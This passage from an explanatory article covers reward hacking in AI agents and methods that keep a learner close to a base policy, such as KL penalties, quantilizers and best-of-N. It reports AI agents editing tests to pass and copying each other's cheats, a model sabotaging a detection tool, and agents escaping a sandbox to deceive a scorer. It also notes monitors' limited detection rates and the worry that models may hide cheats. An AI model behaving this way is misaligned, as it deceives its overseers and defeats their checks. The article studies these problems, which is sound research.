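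Models also cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them stop and report a faulty task. On one version of the large projects, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. On the short programs, instructions to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. This fits the earlier arithmetic about faking, since stopping gives the agent an acceptable option when honest work can't pass.

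*EvilGenie* (2025) found that hidden tests added little to the detection of cheating, while an AI judge that examined the agent's work did very well in unambiguous cases. An agent may fail a hidden test because of an ordinary mistake, which a judge can distinguish from cheating.

Judges struggle when there is more to examine. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats in Zhong and colleagues' short programs, but 42–65% in the large projects. HackBench, a test from Meta that 杨 (2026) describes in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, asks monitors to find the exact cheating commands in records of AI research agents. A record contains 264 commands on average, and typically only one of them is a cheat. A monitor that wrongly flagged just 1% of honest commands would raise two or three false alarms for each real case. The score combines precision (the share of flagged commands that are cheats) and recall (the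 share of cheats flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100. A monitor with 70% precision and 60% recall would score about the same.

Asking the model whether it cheated is also unreliable. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left the cheat out of their written reasoning. Reasoning was more revealing in Anthropic's review of about 1,600 records of Claude agents doing alignment research, where a monitor found 39 attempts to cheat, including stealing the test answers from a remote system. Anthropic thought it had caught most attempts because the model's misbehaviour still tended to appear in its reasoning, but warned that this may not hold for later models.

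### When cheating spreads

A learner rewarded for faking results may learn more than how to fake them. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's development, chosen because those cheats worked on them. One cheat was to end the program with a success code before the tests could run.

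IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model's scores on every test of misalignment rose sharply when it learned to cheat, although nobody had trained it on those tests. When the team asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Three things reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. Ordinary safety training on conversations helped only partly. According to The Decoder, the model then behaved well in chat but stayed misaligned when programming. When the model was told that cheating was allowed, it still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, probably because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to break rules.

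This remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding that strict instructions reduce cheating, though the two seem to conflict. Zhong and colleagues gave instructions to finished models, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the instructions during training that rewarded cheating anyway. Forbidding cheating during such training teaches the model to disobey. Inoculation leaves the faked results in place, so it limits the damage from a bad measurement without improving the measurement. The experiment also made cheating unusually easy to learn, by describing the tricks in advance and using only tasks that allowed them.

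Models can also learn to cheat by imitating each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

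A cheat in a shared record shows other agents a method they might not have found alone, so deleting it matters more than labelling it as wrong. Something similar happened outside a controlled experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

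Developers are trying to remove training tasks that reward such behaviour. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can make models increasingly seek reward during training, even against their developers' intentions.

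The low cheating rates at the top of Gray Swan's list suggest that developers have made real progress, but a model that recognises a test can also lower its rate by behaving well there or by hiding its cheats better. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard set-up. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The tests differ, so the two results can't show how large the improvement was. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release.

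## Seeking outcomes while staying close to the teacher's behaviour

Much of the cheating in the previous section involved actions a conscientious teacher would never take. A designer might therefore reward results but limit how far the learner can move from its teacher's behaviour. How much safety this adds depends on how safe it is to copy the teacher.

### The safety case for copying

Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people in that position would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, so training it to imitate humans discourages this behaviour. They still see long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning as a serious threat, because they are trained to be competent instead of to resemble people.

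Most of the six objections they answer involve some part of the imitator pursuing goals of its own. David Krueger raised one of them in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People's decisions come partly from planning, so a good imitator will probably learn a planning process, though not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan only a few months ahead, while the imitator learns to plan indefinitely far ahead. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and noted that small errors in copying might be harmless.

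Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would count against the view that people are unlimited planners, because even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to be sure of success. A model could treat people as human in most situations and as unlimited planners in a few, but this is more complicated than treating them as human throughout. The reply is convincing for situations like those in the data but weaker for new ones, because the two explanations may have made the same predictions so far.

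Another objection, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that the network might contain a planner that imitates well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this planner would only approve the output of another part of the network, which works out what a human would do. Something that always approved would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

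Their case is also only about extinction. A faithful copy of someone who cuts corners will cut corners too.

The guarantee weakens when the copy is inexact. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites an older result about how mistakes build up. Suppose a copy errs with probability ε per action in the situations its teacher gets into. Over T actions, it may make up to T²ε mistakes instead of Tε, because one mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrations never covered. For instance, a cloned driver that drifts onto the grass has no examples of driving on grass. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, the copy may make up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

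Rare disasters are a separate problem, because the usual training loss barely penalises them. If a copy does something terrible once in a million actions and is otherwise perfect, its average loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat.

### A penalty for moving away from the base policy

The most common compromise starts from a *base policy*, often a model trained to imitate people, and trains the learner to maximise

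expected reward − β × KL(learner ‖ base policy)

This penalty limits changes in the learner's behaviour, whereas side-effect penalties limit changes to the world. The smaller β is, the further the learner can move from the base policy to gain reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in full. Write π(y) for the learner's probability of behaviour y, π₀(y) for the base policy's, and R(y) for the reward. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another can't bring any gain, so

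R(y) − β ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

must have the same value for every behaviour the learner uses. Rearranging this gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

The learner therefore multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

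Suppose a programming agent can fix a bug honestly, which earns an average reward of 0.6, or edit the tests, which always earns 1. The base policy edits the tests once in a thousand attempts.

| β | How often the trained agent edits the tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 75% |

The penalty makes cheating rare only if β is large compared with the extra reward for cheating. But a β of 1 would also do little to favour a good honest fix over a bad one.

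### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Her *quantilizer*, summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the base policy's actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), weighted by how often the base policy takes them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. An optimiser with a flawed idea of a good apple might pick the rotten one every time.

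Restricting the choice to a fraction q can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ [base(a) / q] × h(a) = (1/q) × (base policy's expected harm)

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. If the base policy's expected harm is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's is at most 0.1. The programming agent would reach this limit. Edited tests make up 0.1% of its attempts and earn the most, so they fill a tenth of the top 1%, and the quantilizer cheats 10% of the time.

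The bound applies to a single choice. An agent that quantilizes each of two successive steps with q = 0.01 could make a harmful pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as under the base policy. MIRI's summary notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and that how well they work depends heavily on the base policy.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an optimiser learned to lean until the robot fell over. The quantilizers were networks trained to copy the highest-scoring human attempts. They beat the optimisers on all three tasks. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only on hopping, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball,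 one of those two, so errors in copying may have mattered more than the choice of q.

A widely used method called *best-of-N* works similarly. A system samples N actions from the base policy, scores them, and carries out the highest-scoring one. It can choose a harmful action only if at least one of the N samples is harmful, so the harm is at most N times the base policy's. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 simulated robot tasks. A second simulator, with deliberate errors such as misjudging object positions by about 10 cm, predicted what each action would do.

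When the number of samples, N, rose from 1 to 75, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the predictions were perfect. The trend reversed in some cases. In one group of tasks, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as N rose from 30 to 75. That is only 6 attempts out of 50, in a group the team selected because it showed the effect. But another count makes the cause clear. With more samples to search, the system chose more unsafe actions because it wrongly predicted they were safe, with 95 such actions when N was 5 and 161 when N was 75.

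The bound doesn't help here, because the base policy already broke a safety rule in 10.3% of attempts, and 75 times that is more than 100%. Such a limit is useful only when the base policy very rarely causes harm.

Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing among the 75 samples with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score, much as they do in the solution to the penalised objective. At the best settings, this raised safe completion by about 4 points for two types of prediction error and by about 1 point for the third. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a similar form of hedging helps language models, and proved that for a broad class of such methods, the true reward rises and then falls as selection gets stronger.

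### Choosing a base policy for an unequal learner

Both the penalty and the quantilizer multiply the base policy's probabilities, so an action that the base policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however much reward it would earn. This makes these methods attractive for safety, but it is a problem when the learner needs to act differently from its teacher.

If the base policy is the human from the block-stacking example, the robot may never stack slowly and can only let the pile collapse.

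The designer could instead use the robot's own attempt at copying as the base policy. Suppose this policy lets the pile collapse 97% of the time and stacks slowly 2% of the time. The other 1% of the time, it wedges the blocks against the camera so that they look stacked, which the human never does. If the slow stack and the wedged blocks each earn a reward of 1 and β is 0.2, the reward multiplies both their probabilities by e⁵, or about 148, before all three probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The robot then stacks slowly 55% of the time and fools the camera 27% of the time. The new base policy allows slow stacking, but it no longer rules out everything the human wouldn't do.

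Carey's analysis shows that this trade-off is unavoidable. If a strategy takes an action that the base policy never takes, the demonstrations put no limit on how bad the result could be. A designer can also use the teacher's behaviour only as a starting point, like the hand pose in the plate task, but then nothing limits how far the learner moves away from that behaviour.

A language model gives every possible token some probability, so every answer remains possible. The penalty for always doing something that the base policy does once in a billion attempts is ln(10⁹), or about 21 nats. In practice, though, a learner won't discover that something so rare is worth doing. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after outcome training, allowing hundreds or thousands of attempts at each question. Out of about 3,400 questions, one small model, trained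 with a penalty and occasional updates to its base policy, solved 48 that the original model never had, but failed to solve 175 that the original had solved. *SAGE* (2026) proposes deliberately loosening the restriction by steering exploration towards correct answers that the base policy rarely gives.

### When the base policy is itself a copy

The base policy is usually a model that has learned to predict people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model may not keep the learner close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, while the model takes it 0.1% of the time but otherwise matches them, and the learner copies the model exactly. The learner's KL divergence from the model is zero, and the people's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats, but the learner's divergence from the people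 is infinite.

Their main argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every explanation a computer could run, and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. Compare two explanations of the data:

- People act like people.
- People act like people until some event happens for the first time, and then they maximise the reward.

Until the event happens, the two explanations make identical predictions, so data can't favour either one. If the second takes 30 more bits to describe, its weight stays at about a billionth of the first's. A learner could wait for the event and then maximise reward for the rest of its run, for a total penalty of at most about 30 × ln 2, or 21 nats. More training data helps extremely slowly, because some simple event will always be missing from the data.

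The reply to Krueger is weakest here. If the model only imitates, an explanation with a weight of one in a billion hardly matters, because the model will almost never act on it. But a learner that maximises reward has an incentive to find such behaviour and make it common.

In the experiment, an AI agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The language model Mixtral generated the student's lines and was also the agent's base policy. The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

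With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student soon fell silent too, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first silences used up much of the budget. After that, the base policy predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of it. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. In longer conversations with the same budget, silence was at least as frequent.

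A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce a behaviour that the base policy produces once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. A judge model preferred the untrained base policy's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

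The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a learner can use a small budget to switch to a simple behaviour unlike a person's, but it does not show that maximising reward is generally simple to describe. It also included only a few runs, all with the same base model.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues instead make the base policy more cautious. The policy keeps several plausible models of the teacher and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the policy asks the teacher what to do.

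Suppose one model gives probabilities of 0.6 to turning left and 0.4 to turning right, and another gives 0.5 to each. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it turns left 50% of the time, turns right 40% of the time, and asks for help the other 10%. If one of the models is exactly right about the teacher, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the teacher does, and gives zero to any action the teacher never takes. A learner penalised for moving away from this base policy is therefore at least as restricted as one penalised for moving away from the teacher.

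Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried this imitator on a made-up travel agency that recommends restaurants to fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations, it asked for help about 490 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. They also proved that requests for help become rare over time.

No one yet knows how to do this efficiently with large neural networks. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it may leave out a possibility that matters.

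Asking for help also works only if the learner can use the answer. The block-stacking robot would ask what to do, and the human would show it another 3-second stack. Slow stacking would still have zero probability, so the robot would have to keep asking.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea to finished outputs by comparing the probabilities that several models assign to each one. The method tends to accept an output if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it, and gives no answer if it accepts nothing in R tries. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest models in the group. If those models produce something unsafe once in a million times on average and R is 100, the limit is one in 10,000. But the method may seldom give an answer if the models rarely agree, even when they are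 all harmless, and it would discard a brilliant output that only one model could produce.

### How well penalties work in practice

Tests of KL penalties on language models give mixed results. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on another model's scores, with the penalty weight β set at several values up to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every setting. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), by contrast, reports that a penalty helped a great deal when the learner trained on an ordinary learned reward. With a deliberately pessimistic reward, the learner did better without the penalty, even though it moved far from the base policy. Where a designer can improve the reward, doing so may therefore work better than restraining the learner.

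A penalty can also make a model less accurate. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing the share of wrong answers that passed the check. Raising β to 0.3 stopped this and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the model to the base policy's mix of right and wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains this more generally: a penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some recent developers leave the penalty out.

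### Giving the teacher AI tools

Designers can make the teacher more capable instead of loosening the limit on the learner. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggests that an AI could copy a person who is working with another AI. The person decides what to do, a program carries out the basic movements, and the new AI learns from what they do together.

This could solve the block-stacking problem. If the human says which block goes where and a program moves the robot's arm at a speed it can manage, the demonstrations will include stacks that take 10 seconds. The robot can then copy them, and a penalty or quantilizer based on them will allow slow stacking. The guarantee is now that the robot does nothing this person and this program wouldn't do together, which is reassuring only if the program is safe.

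Designers can train models by imitation in repeated rounds. A person answers questions, and a model learns to copy the answers. The person then splits a harder question into parts, gives the parts to copies of that model and combines the results. A new model learns to copy the answers that the person and the models produce together, and it becomes the assistant for the next round. In principle, this combined teacher can keep growing more capable, even though each model learns only by imitation.

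Each round depends on how well the models learned in the rounds before. Suppose the first model answers 98% of questions correctly, the person splits each harder question into ten parts, and every part must be right. Together they succeed 0.98¹⁰ of the time, or about 82%. If the next model copies the team perfectly and the person again splits each question into ten, the success rate falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

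Checking can prevent much of this loss. If three assistants answer each part and the person takes the majority answer, a 2% error rate falls to about 0.12%, and the first team succeeds 99% of the time. But this assumes the assistants err independently, and copies of one model will often make the same mistake. A person can catch some of these mistakes, but that gets harder as the questions go beyond what the person could answer alone.

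A person with assistants may also reintroduce optimisation. If the person asks for a hundred plans and picks the one that looks best, the team is doing best-of-N with the person's judgement as the score. Unlike an automatic search during training, the person can decide how many plans to request and which to examine closely. But a model that copies the team will still learn to produce plans chosen for how good they look.
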